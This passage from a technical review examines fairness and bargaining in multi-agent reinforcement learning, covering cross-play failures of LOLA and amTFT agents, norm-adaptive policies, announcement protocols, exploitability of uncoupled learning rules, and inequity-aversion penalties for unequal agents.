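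U_i = r_i − α max(0, R_j − R_i) − β max(0, R_i − R_j)

where r_i is its latest reward, and R_i and R_j are each agent's total over the last two rounds. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, an agent minds being behind but not being ahead, which they call pure loss aversion.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla ran 100 pairs of agents for 10,000 rounds each and measured how evenly they shared the high reward. Loss-averse pairs reached an even division sooner than ordinary Q-learners in both versions. Ordinary Q-learners could always reach turn-taking in the simpler version, but only with a discount factor above 0.995, a learning rate below 0.5 and more than 100,000 rounds. In the moving version, ordinary Q-learners sometimes switched direction endlessly, so the researchers had to cap the length of each round.

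Agents can divide rewards evenly without strictly alternating, as *The Coordination Gap* showed for other Q-learners. But the formula gives these agents a reason to take turns. An agent that always gets the low reward L while the other gets the high reward H has an adjusted reward of L − 0.5 × 2(H − L), or 2L − H. If H is at least twice L, this is no better than the zero it would get from a tie, so the agent loses nothing by contesting the high reward. Once the agents alternate, their two-round totals are equal and the penalty disappears. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla say using two rounds was important for their results.

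In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the same formula would give the column player an average adjusted reward of −2 at B, 0 under alternation and 2 at S, so column would prefer S to alternation. Row's rewards would not change, because row never earns less than column. Loss aversion would therefore strengthen column's preference for S without making row more willing to accept it.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

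For LOLA in the coin game, the most direct test of reciprocity is to set η to zero and change nothing else, which would make the agents naive learners. If they still reached mostly equal outcomes, opponent shaping could not be the cause. A useful second test would be to remove the policies' memory, because an agent that cannot remember what its partner did has little way to reward or punish it. Researchers could also pair a trained Blue with a scripted Red that sometimes grabs and sometimes joins, and check whether Blue takes more solo coins after Red grabs.

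To test the effect of ease of learning, an experiment could let the first agent to reach a cooperation coin hold it until the other arrives. This would make cooperation much easier to discover without changing either coin's reward. Blue should end up taking fewer solo coins if they are mainly an early habit, but its behaviour should change much less if it is holding out for a larger share.

Raising the payoffs at B in the matrix game from (4, 1) to (8, 1) would show whether utilitarian training sometimes ends at S because of a pull towards equality or because the policies get stuck. B would become more unequal, so a pull towards equality should produce at least as many runs that end at S. If the policies are getting stuck, fewer runs should end there. By the same gradient calculation as before, the share of starting points that lead to S would then fall from about 40% to 19%.

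Dividing row's payoffs by four would test for a bias towards equality under any training method. The payoffs would become (1, 1) at B and (0.5, 2) at S, so the equal split would move from S to B. Agents drawn to equality should switch to B, while agents that favour S for some other reason should keep choosing S.

These tests need more than the 40 runs in the March draft, and they must include every run, even those researchers would normally discard. Distinguishing a 65% lean from an even split takes about 85 runs at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a 55% lean, which reward scale alone produced in the gradient calculation, would take nearly 800.

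## When separately trained agents meet

In their March draft, Stastny and colleagues paired policies from different training runs. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, amTFT agents trained for different welfare functions earned nothing when they played each other. The table gives the average payoffs and how often the players must have met at each concert to produce them.

| Cross-play pairing | Row's average | Column's average | Both at B | Both at S | Missed |
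|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT, both utilitarian | 3.87 | 0.97 | about 97% | about 0% | about 3% |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| LOLA | 1.30 | 0.70 | about 20% | about 25% | about 55% |

Agents with the same welfare function kept nearly all of their self-play payoffs, which were (3.97, 1.01) for utilitarian pairs and (2, 2) for inequity-averse pairs. In a mixed pair, the utilitarian agent went to B every round and the inequity-averse agent went to S.

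The players missed each other every time, whichever player had which function. When row was utilitarian and column was inequity-averse, each player went to its own favourite concert. When the functions were swapped, each went to the concert the other preferred.

As described earlier, Stastny and colleagues discarded utilitarian policies that had learned to play S. Without this filter, the contrast between same-goal and mixed pairs would probably be smaller. If a tenth of the utilitarian policies in the sample played S, for example, two utilitarian agents from different runs would play different actions 18% of the time, and a utilitarian agent and an inequity-averse one would both play S in a tenth of their pairings.

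LOLA agents fell from (2.69, 1.34) in self-play to (1.30, 0.70) in cross-play. The 40 sampled cross-play pairs are too few to show whether the agents were randomising. Their average is very close to (1.33, 0.67), the payoffs of the equilibrium in which the players randomise independently. But if half the runs had learned always to play B and half always to play S, random pairs would match half the time and average (1.5, 0.75). Two players who each toss a private coin would also average (1.5, 0.75), so LOLA agents from different runs did no better than that.

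Stastny and colleagues suggest that LOLA learns strategies like tit-for-tat, which punish departures from one particular pattern of play, so policies from separate runs punish each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, they found that every cross-play pair of LOLA policies cooperated.

In richer settings, too, separately trained agents do not always develop incompatible habits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compares self-play with cross-play for driving agents from five training seeds, including agents transferred between Boston and Singapore in both directions. Success rates in cross-play closely matched those in self-play. Drivers have little reason to differ over what counts as a good drive, though they may disagree about who goes first.

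### The normalised score

To compare failures across games, Stastny and colleagues needed a score that did not favour either side of the dispute. Their normalised score takes a set W of welfare functions and gives a pair of policies credit for the function on which it does best:

score = max over w in W of (w(outcome) − w(disagreement)) / (best possible w − w(disagreement))

An outcome scores 1 if it is optimal under at least one function in the set, and 0 if none of the functions rates it above the disagreement point.

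In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The total is at most 5, the smaller payoff at most 2 and the Nash product at most 4.5, which gives these scores:

| Functions in W | (4, 1) | Alternation, (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) | Independent randomising, (1.33, 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Egalitarian | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Utilitarian and egalitarian | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
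| Those two and Nash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Stastny and colleagues used the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions for amTFT. With a penalty weight of 1 on the current round's gap, the inequity-averse function equals the sum of the payoffs minus their difference, which is twice the smaller payoff, so it gives the same scores as the egalitarian function. Alternation is Pareto-optimal and is the recommended outcome under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions, but it then scores 0.9 instead of 1, only because the set includes neither function.

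Adding a function to W can raise a score but never lower it. A large enough set would give every Pareto-optimal outcome a perfect score, including some that few people would defend. Choosing W therefore means judging which disagreements are reasonable, and scores from studies that use different sets aren't directly comparable.

Scoring each pair and then averaging can also give a different result from averaging the payoffs first. If half the pairs end at (4, 1) and half at (2, 2), each pair scores 1, but their average payoffs are (3, 1.5), which scores 0.9 with the same two functions.

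The disagreement point also needs care in the coin games, because Stastny and colleagues define it differently in each. In the ordinary coin game, it is both agents grabbing every coin, while in the asymmetric one, it is both agents punishing each other perfectly so that nobody collects anything. The payoff is (0, 0) in both cases. Two greedy agents therefore score 0 in the ordinary game but well above 0 in the asymmetric one, where a middling score is weak evidence of cooperation. With the illustrative rewards used earlier, two greedy agents earn 4 each per pickup and the best equal split is 5.6 each, so mutual greed would score about 0.71.

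By this measure, agents in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game typically cooperated in cross-play. In the two asymmetric bargaining games, scores dropped mildly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The exception was LOLA in the asymmetric coin game, where the "utilitarian" and egalitarian groups differed so little that pairing agents across them caused little extra failure.

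### Agents that can change their norm

An amTFT(w) agent follows one norm of cooperation and cannot adapt when its partner follows another. In the matrix game it ignores the disagreement, and in the coin game it may treat the disagreement as defection and punish its partner. Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far in the game.

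A norm, in their definition, has three parts for each player: the policies that comply with it, a rule for judging whether someone has deviated, and the policies that punish deviation. In the repeated asymmetric battle of the sexes, one norm is for both players to go to B every round and to keep going to B if the other does not. Another is the same but with S in place of B. A norm-adaptive policy has at least two norms available, and for each of them, some history of play would lead the policy to follow it.

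Their example is amTFT(W), where the capital letter stands for a set of welfare functions instead of a single one. The agent starts with one function from its set, chosen at random or by preference. It then makes two checks in order:

1. If the partner appears to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws a new function from its own set.
2. If the partner is defecting, the agent punishes it, as in the original method.

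The order protects a partner with a different idea of fairness from being mistaken for a cheat.

Suppose both players in the matrix game accept both functions, but row starts as a utilitarian and column starts as inequity-averse. In the first round, row goes to B, column goes to S, and both earn 0. Row accepts inequity aversion, and an inequity-averse partner would have gone to S, so row draws again instead of punishing column. Column does the same. If both draw evenly between the two functions, the second round has four equally likely results: both go to B, both go to S, or they mismatch in one of two ways. They draw again after a mismatch and stay where they are after a match.

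Agents that disagree miss two rounds on average, counting the first. Half of these encounters settle at (4, 1) and half at (2, 2), so the average payoffs are (3, 1.5) before accounting for the delay and about (2.77, 1.38) after discounting at a factor of 0.96. This assumes that each agent recognises the disagreement after a single round, which is easy when the choice is between two concerts and much harder on a grid.

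In the matrix game experiments, amTFT(W) agents came close to the line of efficient outcomes. They failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions had none in common. Stastny and colleagues describe the implementation as deliberately simple, since a person must list the welfare functions in advance and write the switching procedure by hand. They suggest that later agents might learn to deliberate about which principle to use, for instance by comparing the axioms behind each one.

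### Who gives way in the coin game

The asymmetric coin game gave a less even result. These are the normalised scores that Stastny and colleagues report for cross-play between amTFT(W) agents, with one player's set down the side and the other's across the top:

| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
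| Both functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two pairings combine a strict utilitarian with a strictly inequity-averse agent. One scored 0.12, by far the worst result in the table, and the other scored 0.92, better than two utilitarians scored together.

The damage probably depends on each agent insisting on the outcome that favours it. As in the earlier example with Red and Blue, the worse-paid player claims solo coins only if its goal is equality, and the better-paid player punishes those claims only if its goal is the largest total. If the goals are swapped, the worse-paid player makes no solo claims for the other to punish.

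The paper does not state which player the cooperation coin favours, so this reading rests on the pattern of scores. But the scores would be hard to explain under the opposite reading, because two agents that each aimed for a smaller payoff for themselves would then have almost entirely failed to cooperate, while two that each aimed for a larger one would have done well.

In the matrix game, both pairings scored 0. Mutual generosity fails there because two players who each defer to the other end up at different concerts. In the coin game, an agent can decline a coin without obstructing the others.

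The score of 0.12 also indicates how harsh the punishment was. In the earlier ten-pickup example, the totals of 42 and 46 after Red's two punishments would score 0.75. For the score to fall to 0.12, the agents must have collected very little for most of the episode. The punishments may have triggered each other, since Blue's policy can treat Red's refusal to take a cooperation coin as defection and punish Red in return.

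Flexibility recovered most of the lost score, but it helped more when the utilitarian had it. In the pairing that scored 0.12, giving both functions to the utilitarian raised the score to 0.91, while giving both to the inequity-averse agent raised it only to 0.69. A strict utilitarian still treats a fair claim as defection, so it may punish a flexible partner before that partner switches. A flexible utilitarian can recognise the claim and allow it. The table has no standard errors, so differences of a few hundredths, such as 0.91 against 0.95, may not be meaningful.

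### What flexibility costs

When a flexible agent meets an inflexible one, they end up at the outcome the inflexible agent prefers. If row accepts both functions and column accepts only the inequity-averse one, row keeps drawing until it reaches S, and the result is (2, 2). Row does better than the 0 it would get by insisting on B, but column gets its favourite outcome because it accepts no alternative.

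Stastny and colleagues write that replacing one welfare function with a set that contains it gives a weak Pareto improvement, meaning that no player does worse. This holds when the partner is inflexible, apart from a few rounds of delay, but it can fail when the partner is flexible. For example, a row player that accepts only the utilitarian function gets 4 against a column player that accepts both functions. If the row player also accepts both, the average payoffs are (3, 1.5), so the row player loses 1.

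An agent can also exploit a flexible partner without being completely rigid. Suppose row draws the utilitarian function nine times in ten, while column draws evenly. They still match with probability 1/2 in each round, so agreement takes no longer, but nine encounters in ten now settle at B. Once settled, the players average (3.8, 1.1) instead of (3, 1.5). If column also draws its own favourite nine times in ten, the split between B and S is even again, so neither player gains from its bias. The chance of a match also falls to 18% per round, and they miss about 4.6 rounds on average before they agree.

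A flexible agent's set of functions limits how much it can lose this way. Row can be led to (2, 2), but not to an outcome worse than that of the least favourable function in its set, so a designer controls the worst case by choosing the set. A narrower set protects the agent from exploitation but makes it more likely that the agent and its partner share no function.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no cleverer policy can avoid this trade-off. Suppose the row player plays its part of an equilibrium that maximises w, while the column player plays its part of a different equilibrium that maximises w′.

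- Column's policy comes from the w′ equilibrium, where row's best response is row's own w′ policy. Whatever row does instead, it cannot earn more than its w′ value.
- Row's policy comes from the w equilibrium, where column's best response is column's own w policy. Column therefore cannot earn more than its w value.

So each player gets at most what it would have got by going along with the other. If each is playing its part of the equilibrium it prefers, that is the lower of its two equilibrium values:

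V_i(cross-play) ≤ min{V_i(w equilibrium), V_i(w′ equilibrium)}

In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, if the row player insists on B and the column player insists on S, they can get at most (2, 1). The amTFT agents got (0, 0).

Stastny and colleagues omit the condition about preferences from their bound, but the bound needs it. Suppose row goes to S until column goes to B, and then goes to B from then on. If column always goes to S, the two policies form an equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). If column instead always goes to B, the players go to different places in the first round and then meet at B forever. With a discount factor of 0.96, row averages 3.84, far above 2, the lower of its two equilibrium values. When each player follows the equilibrium that the other prefers, equilibrium reasoning only rules out payoffs above the player's higher value. This is consistent with the coin-game table,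 where one pairing of opposed goals did badly and the other did well.

The bound matters because any policy that does better against an insistent partner gives that partner a reason to insist. Suppose row plays B with a column that accepts it but settles for S with one that does not. Column gets 1 by accepting B and 2 by holding out, so it should hold out, and playing B is no longer an equilibrium. An agent therefore cannot cooperate fully with partners who hold different norms without rewarding them for insisting on those norms.

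Below the bound, however, two insistent players can do better without rewarding insistence. On discovering that they disagree, they could follow a shared schedule in which they meet at B in a third of the rounds, meet at S in a third, and deliberately stay apart in the rest. Row would average 2 and column would average 1, exactly the bound. Neither would gain by being insistent, because each could get the same by giving in. Staying apart in a third of the rounds removes the reward for holding out. The schedule is still far better than missing every time, though the agents would have to share it in advance or communicate.

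Without such precautions, the outcome can be much worse than the bound. Proposition 1 of the November paper covers repeated games that meet two further conditions. Each of the two welfare functions must have an optimal pair of policies that never randomise, and each player must value its preferred pair above its minimax payoff, which is the most it can get when the other player has fixed on the single action that hurts it most. The proposition states that these games have policies that maximise the two welfare functions in self-play but, in cross-play, leave each player with no more than its minimax payoff from some round onwards.

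The proof constructs policies in which each agent follows its plan until the other departs from it once, then switches permanently to punishing the other with the action that most limits its payoff. Agents from the same training run never trigger this switch, so their policies are still optimal together. When agents with different plans are paired, one starts punishing the other, and the other soon does the same.

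In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, column punishes row most by always going to S, which leaves row with at most 2. Row punishes column most by always going to B, which leaves column with at most 1. These limits are higher than what the players can guarantee alone (4/3 for row and 2/3 for column), because a punisher who never randomises is predictable. Punishing the other player in this game is the same behaviour as insisting on one's own preferred meeting place, so if both punish at once, row goes to B, column goes to S, and both earn 0.

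The proposition proves that there exist policies that perform excellently in self-play but remain in permanent conflict in cross-play. It does not show that training will find such grudging policies, and more forgiving policies can also sustain the same equilibria.

### Announcing acceptable goals

In the March draft, Stastny and colleagues consider agents that can talk before they play. Each developer trains one policy for every welfare function it is willing to accept, and also picks a default policy. The agents announce which welfare functions they accept. If their sets overlap, the protocol draws one function at random from the overlap and each agent plays its policy for that function. Otherwise, both play their defaults. In the draft's example, the defaults are the utilitarian policy for the row player and the inequity-averse policy for the column player.

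The resulting payoffs in the asymmetric battle of the sexes are:

| | Column announces utilitarian | Column announces inequity-averse | Column announces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row announces utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row announces inequity-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Row announces both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

(The draft's text mentions (1.0, 0.3) for a failed agreement, but its table has (0, 0), which is what the default policies produce.)

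Row never gains by announcing only the inequity-averse function, because announcing both is at least as good whatever column announces. Likewise, column never gains by announcing only the utilitarian function. This leaves each player with two sensible options, which are to insist on its favourite or to be flexible and announce both. Row gets 4 if it alone insists, 3 if both are flexible, 2 if column alone insists and 0 if both insist. Column gets 2 if it alone insists, 1.5 if both are flexible, 1 if row alone insists and 0 if both insist. This is a game of Chicken, in which each player does best by insisting while the other is flexible.

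Stastny and colleagues note that two flexible players are not in equilibrium, since either would gain by insisting. One insistent player and one flexible player are in equilibrium, but the table does not determine which player should insist. The players therefore still face a bargaining problem, which now arises earlier, at the announcement stage.

It has made the problem milder, however. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each player randomises, here insisting one time in three. They both insist at once only one time in nine, whereas players who randomise directly between the concerts end up at different ones five times in nine. The average payoffs are about (2.67, 1.33), exactly double those from randomising directly. So even agents that cannot agree on who should be flexible gain a lot from being able to announce.

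Stastny and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. A random draw between efficient outcomes can itself be inefficient. For example, if the players could also reach (3.2, 1.7), both would prefer it to an even draw between B and S, which is worth (3, 1.5). The players also have no reason to agree on an even draw, because row wants more weight on the utilitarian function and column wants less, which leaves them with another bargaining problem. The November paper allows for norms about how to choose between norms, but two developers could disagree about those too.

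Nothing like this happens in a pure coordination game, where the players want the same thing. When the draft applies a similar protocol to such a game, announcing that either action is acceptable is never worse than announcing just one, whatever the partner does.

Research on agents with a shared reward can therefore treat flexibility as plainly good. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate if they know it, such as speaking English or French. It uses a population's cross-play matrix to find which policies are compatible, and it allows for adaptive policies that can follow different conventions with different partners. Some conventions earn more than others, but each pair of agents has one joint return, so a better convention is better for both. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, each cell of that matrix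 would hold a separate return for each agent, and an adaptive agent would have to take into account which convention its partner was steering it towards.

### Learners that see only their own payoffs

The agents discussed so far have stopped learning by the time they meet. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, prove that, for a broad class of learning rules, agents that keep learning together cannot find the largest total payoff without someone being exploited.

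In completely uncoupled learning, each player chooses actions using only its own past actions and payoffs, without seeing what the others did or earned. Researchers have designed rules of this kind that lead players to the outcome with the largest total payoff, provided that everyone uses the same rule and the game is interdependent. A game is interdependent if, whatever actions the players are currently taking, every group that leaves out at least one player can change the payoff of someone outside the group by changing its own actions.

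Their theorem states that no completely uncoupled rule F has both of these properties:

- in every finite interdependent game, if all players use F, they reach only outcomes with the largest total payoff;
- in every finite interdependent game, no player can get a strictly higher long-run payoff by switching alone from F to another completely uncoupled rule.

Reaching an outcome can mean convergence, convergence with probability 1, or stochastic stability, which roughly means that the players spend almost all their time at the outcome as random experimentation becomes rare. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

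In the proof, a deviating player runs F as instructed but feeds it distorted payoffs that exaggerate how good its favourite outcome is. The others cannot detect this because they see only their own payoffs. F therefore runs as if the distorted payoffs were real and leads the players to the outcome with the largest distorted total. Shah and Marden demonstrate this in a prisoner's dilemma, where the deviator raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by getting the other player to cooperate while it defects.

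The same trick works in the asymmetric battle of the sexes. Dividing the payoffs by 10 gives (0.4, 0.1) at B and (0.2, 0.2) at S. The game is interdependent, since each player can always change the other's payoff by going to the other concert. If both players use F, they reach B, where the total is 0.5. Column can change this by feeding its rule any number above 0.3, instead of the true 0.2, whenever they meet at S, and leaving its other payoffs alone. If it uses 0.5, for example, the distorted total is 0.7 at S and still 0.5 at B, so the players settle at S and column's real payoff doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

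Column acts selfishly here, but the result is the equal split. An observer who saw only the outcome might think the learning rule favours equality. Row has no reason to cheat first, since honest learning already gives it its highest possible payoff, but it could respond by exaggerating too. If both players reported nearly 1 for their favourite concert and nearly 0 for everything else, the reported totals at B and S would be almost the same, and maximising the total would no longer settle which concert to choose.

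One established learning rule has a parameter that has the same effect as the distortion. Shah and Marden show that raising it for one player makes the group maximise a weighted total in which that player's payoff counts for more. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the players move from B to S only if the column player's weight is more than twice the row player's. Shah and Marden also construct another learning rule that lets a single player guarantee its own best outcome when everyone else follows the established rule.

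The theorem doesn't apply directly to the agents from 2021. LOLA uses the other player's rewards and policy during training, and amTFT observes its partner's actions, so neither is completely uncoupled. The theorem also requires good behaviour in every finite interdependent game, so some rule might still be safe in a particular game. Shah and Marden suggest that robustness may need communication or coordination, since uncoupled players cannot detect a deviator.

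A deviator may not need to learn. Shah and Marden also prove that no completely uncoupled rule can reliably reach the largest total in every interdependent game when one player always repeats the same action, even if that action is part of the best outcome. In their prisoner's dilemma, the learner comes to defect against a player who always cooperates. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, if the column player always goes to S, a row player using the established rule gets 0.2 at S and nothing at B, so it learns to go to S.

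## Fairness terms when players are unequal

Designers can also try to prevent disputes by building equality into each agent's training objective. The inequity-averse welfare function in the 2021 experiments penalised a pair of agents jointly for the gap between their rewards. Most other work penalises each agent separately, usually through inequity aversion or social value orientation. Both penalties compare the agent's raw reward with those of other agents, which is reasonable when the players are alike but can backfire when they are not.

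### Two penalties for inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted an economic model of human behaviour by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N players, agent i learns from

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where r_i is its own reward and the sums run over the other players j. As in Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's two-player version, α penalises being behind (envy) and β penalises being ahead (guilt). In longer games, the penalties compare fading running totals like those in the 2021 welfare function. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The method is still a common baseline, for instance in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026).

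Social value orientation comes from social psychology. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe how rewards are distributed by an angle:

θ_i = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U_i = r_i − w |θ* − θ_i|

Here θ* is the angle the designer wants and w is the weight of the penalty. A target of 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means all the reward goes to the others. The angle depends on the ratio of the rewards, so 4 against 1 gives the same angle as 40 against 10, whereas inequity aversion depends on the difference.

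In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the two penalties change the payoffs as follows.

| | Row at B | Column at B | Either player at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 5, β = 0.05 | 3.85 | −14 | 2 |
| Social value orientation, θ* = 45°, w = 2 | 2.92 | −0.08 | 2 |

At B, both players are 31° (0.54 radians) from the target angle. Row still prefers B under either penalty, while column dislikes it far more than before. Row would switch to S only if β were above 2/3 or w above about 3.7.

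The penalties can help a lot when players are alike. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste, and in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the group picks too many. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents consistently did the cleaning. In Harvest, a single envious agent could keep the others from overpicking by fining them, although the group lost a great deal of reward to fines.

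A preference for equality is not enough to produce a good outcome, though. McKee and colleagues trained some populations with a target of 45° and others with a target of 90°. In their version of Harvest, the 45° populations shared rewards almost equally, with an equality score of 0.97 out of 1, but collected a total reward of only 666. The 90° populations collected 1,553 with an equality score of 0.29. In Cleanup, the 45° populations earned almost nothing.

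### Closing the gap by defecting

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) rewrites two-player inequity aversion so that an agent that is behind values an outcome at (1 + α) times its own payoff minus α times the other player's. This form makes the main weakness of inequity aversion easy to see, which is that the agent benefits from any loss to the other player, even if it gains nothing itself.

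In a small test game by Hughes and colleagues, one agent starts with half as many apples as the other and can press a button that destroys the richer agent's uncollected apples. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, but envious ones did. This spite is often useful in a symmetric dilemma, where the player who is ahead has usually defected, but when the game gives players unequal rewards, the player who is ahead may have done nothing wrong.

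Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, built a coin game with unequal players. A high-reward agent gets 1.5 for any coin it takes, and a low-reward agent gets 0.5. The high-reward agent loses 3 when the other agent takes its coin, while the low-reward agent loses only 1.

| Behaviour | High-reward agent | Low-reward agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes only its own coins | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
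| Low-reward agent takes one of the other's coins | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| High-reward agent takes one of the other's coins | 9 | 1 | 10 |

A single theft by the low-reward agent makes the payoffs equal and destroys 4 points. If inequity aversion applies to these totals, the theft raises the low-reward agent's score by 0.5 + 5α, compared with 0.5 for a purely selfish agent, so the envy term makes stealing more tempting. Guilt would discourage a second theft if β were above 0.1. It would stop the high-reward agent from stealing only if β were above 0.5, and no single β suits both agents well.

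Here too, the total payoff is an incomplete measure, because it rises by 0.5 whichever agent takes the low-reward agent's coin. If the high-reward agent takes it, that agent gains 1.5 and the owner loses 1. Agents trained to maximise the total would therefore have no reason to leave the low-reward agent's coins alone, and an average of the two agents' returns would not reveal the theft.

This can happen even though the game passes the usual tests for a social dilemma. Demir and colleagues check each player's payoffs separately, and both players earn more from mutual cooperation than from alternately exploiting and being exploited. In a symmetric game, this condition guarantees that mutual cooperation yields a larger total payoff than one-sided defection, but in an asymmetric game it guarantees this only on average over the two possible defectors.

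### What unequal agents learned

Demir and colleagues tested four unequal games, two based on the coin game and two on Harvest. Their Harvest has ten agents, which can zap each other out of play for 25 steps.

| Game | Agents | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | one high-reward, one low-reward | reward per coin and loss from theft, as above |
| Coins, unequal effects | one standard, one "spawn-biased" | after the spawn-biased agent takes the other's coin, only its own coins appear for 25 steps |
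| Harvest, unequal rewards | five high-reward, five low-reward | 1.5 or 0.5 per apple |
| Harvest, unequal effects | five standard, five "wide-zap" | size of the zapping beam |

The agents learned independently by deep Q-learning, with ten training runs for each method. The baselines were selfish agents, inequity-averse agents, and agents with a social value orientation of 45°. Demir and colleagues chose the weights for the two fairness methods by grid search and checked them in symmetric versions of the games.

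In Coins with unequal rewards, selfish agents took every coin and earned about zero on average. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but less from the high-reward agent, as the thresholds for β would suggest. Social value orientation barely improved on selfishness, but unequal rewards are probably not the only cause, because it also did worse than inequity aversion in the symmetric game.

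In Harvest with unequal rewards, selfish agents depleted the apples, and the low-reward ones zapped more. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for falling behind. But picking an apple would still have narrowed the gap, so the formula gave the low-reward agents no direct reason to stop. More likely, penalties they could hardly control masked the small reward from each apple. The high-reward agents scored well on sustainability, which measures how late in the episode agents collect their rewards, but this was partly because half the group had stopped moving.

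With social value orientation, both types of agent zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were zapping them to reduce the reward gap. This is the most likely explanation, since a high-reward agent would move further from its own target by zapping others, but the averages don't directly show who zapped whom.

In Coins, the selfish spawn-biased agent earned less than its partner because each theft filled the board with the agent's own coins, and the partner took most of them. Inequity aversion helped in this game. In Harvest, it raised returns and reduced conflict overall but widened the gap between wide-zap and standard agents.

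### Three changes to the penalties

Demir and colleagues changed both methods in three ways. The main change is to compare each agent's position within its own range:

ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min)

where e_i is the agent's fading running total and the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. The fairness penalty uses ê_i, while the agent's ordinary reward stays the same. This also repairs a flaw in the reward angle. If one player has 1 and the other has −1, both get an angle of −45°, although one may be exploiting the other. Scaled values are never negative, so this cannot happen.

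They also multiply each agent's penalty by its own weight, φ. They describe this as holding advantaged agents to a higher standard, but the values they chose do not quite do that. In Coins with unequal rewards, the inequity-averse weights were 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward one. The high-reward agent's rewards are three times the other's, so these weights only keep the penalty in proportion to the rewards. Once the ranges have settled, the two agents face the same learning problem in different units. In Harvest, the weights were 6 and 4, but an apple was again worth three times as much to the high-reward agents. Their penalty was half as heavy as the low-reward agents' penalty, relative to the value of an apple.

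The last change limits what agents know. In Harvest, each agent sees only an 11-by-11 window and keeps an estimate of every other agent's scaled total. It updates the estimates for agents in view and asks them for their latest estimates of the rest. Only Harvest tests this limit properly, because the window in Coins covers the whole board. The estimates in Harvest stayed fairly recent, but the method relies on honest reports. An agent that understated its own total could increase the guilt term in other agents' rewards, much as Shah and Marden's deviator profits from distorted payoffs.

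With all three changes, both agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to take only their own coins under inequity aversion, and mostly their own under social value orientation. In Harvest with unequal rewards, low-reward agents went back to collecting apples, and high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of play. Agents trained with the new versions also learned to cooperate faster in Coins with unequal effects, and most of the difference between standard and wide-zap agents in Harvest disappeared.

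These are substantial improvements, but Demir and colleagues tested the changes only together. The weights φ also made the penalties stronger. If single coins set the ranges in the unequal-reward coin game, each agent's scaled penalty was about 2.7 times the baseline's for the same gap in raw reward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better comparison. Testing raw rewards with separate weights would help distinguish the two effects.

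### Whether scaling by range is fairer

Scaling is a good way to detect defection when it is clear what cooperation means. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the first-time offender serves one year and the repeat offender serves six. If only the repeat offender defects, the first-time offender serves three years and the repeat offender serves five, so the defector still looks worse off. After scaling, both prisoners score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, while the repeat offender's defection gives the defector 1 and the other prisoner 0.

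Two cooperators do not always match in this way. Demir and colleagues list four asymmetric prisoner's dilemmas from earlier research. If we apply their formula to the payoffs, mutual cooperation puts both players at the same level in two of the games. In another, the players get 0.73 and 0.85, so one full cooperator would still seem to be behind the other.

Scaling is more doubtful as an account of fair shares. It treats one year and six years in prison as equal outcomes because each prisoner is equally far from their own worst case. That may be reasonable if the extra five years are deserved, but the result would be the same if they came from a clerical error. Like relative utilitarianism, scaling compares utilities between players by treating each player's whole range, rather than each point of utility, as worth the same.

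Because the range comes from experience, an agent that has never earned more than 1 gets a perfect score at 1, even if it could have earned 4. A player whose rewards others have always kept low may therefore look fully satisfied.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tests another comparison, in which agents cannot see others' rewards, so each estimates them from what the same items would be worth to itself. In a five-agent Cleanup game, an apple was worth 2 to two agents and 1 to the others. With inequity aversion, the poorest agent earned 224 under this method and 117 when agents saw the true rewards. In one inequity-averse version, all agents ate almost the same number of apples, so the two high-value agents earned about twice as much as the rest. This unequal split of reward could also count as fair under a scaled comparison.

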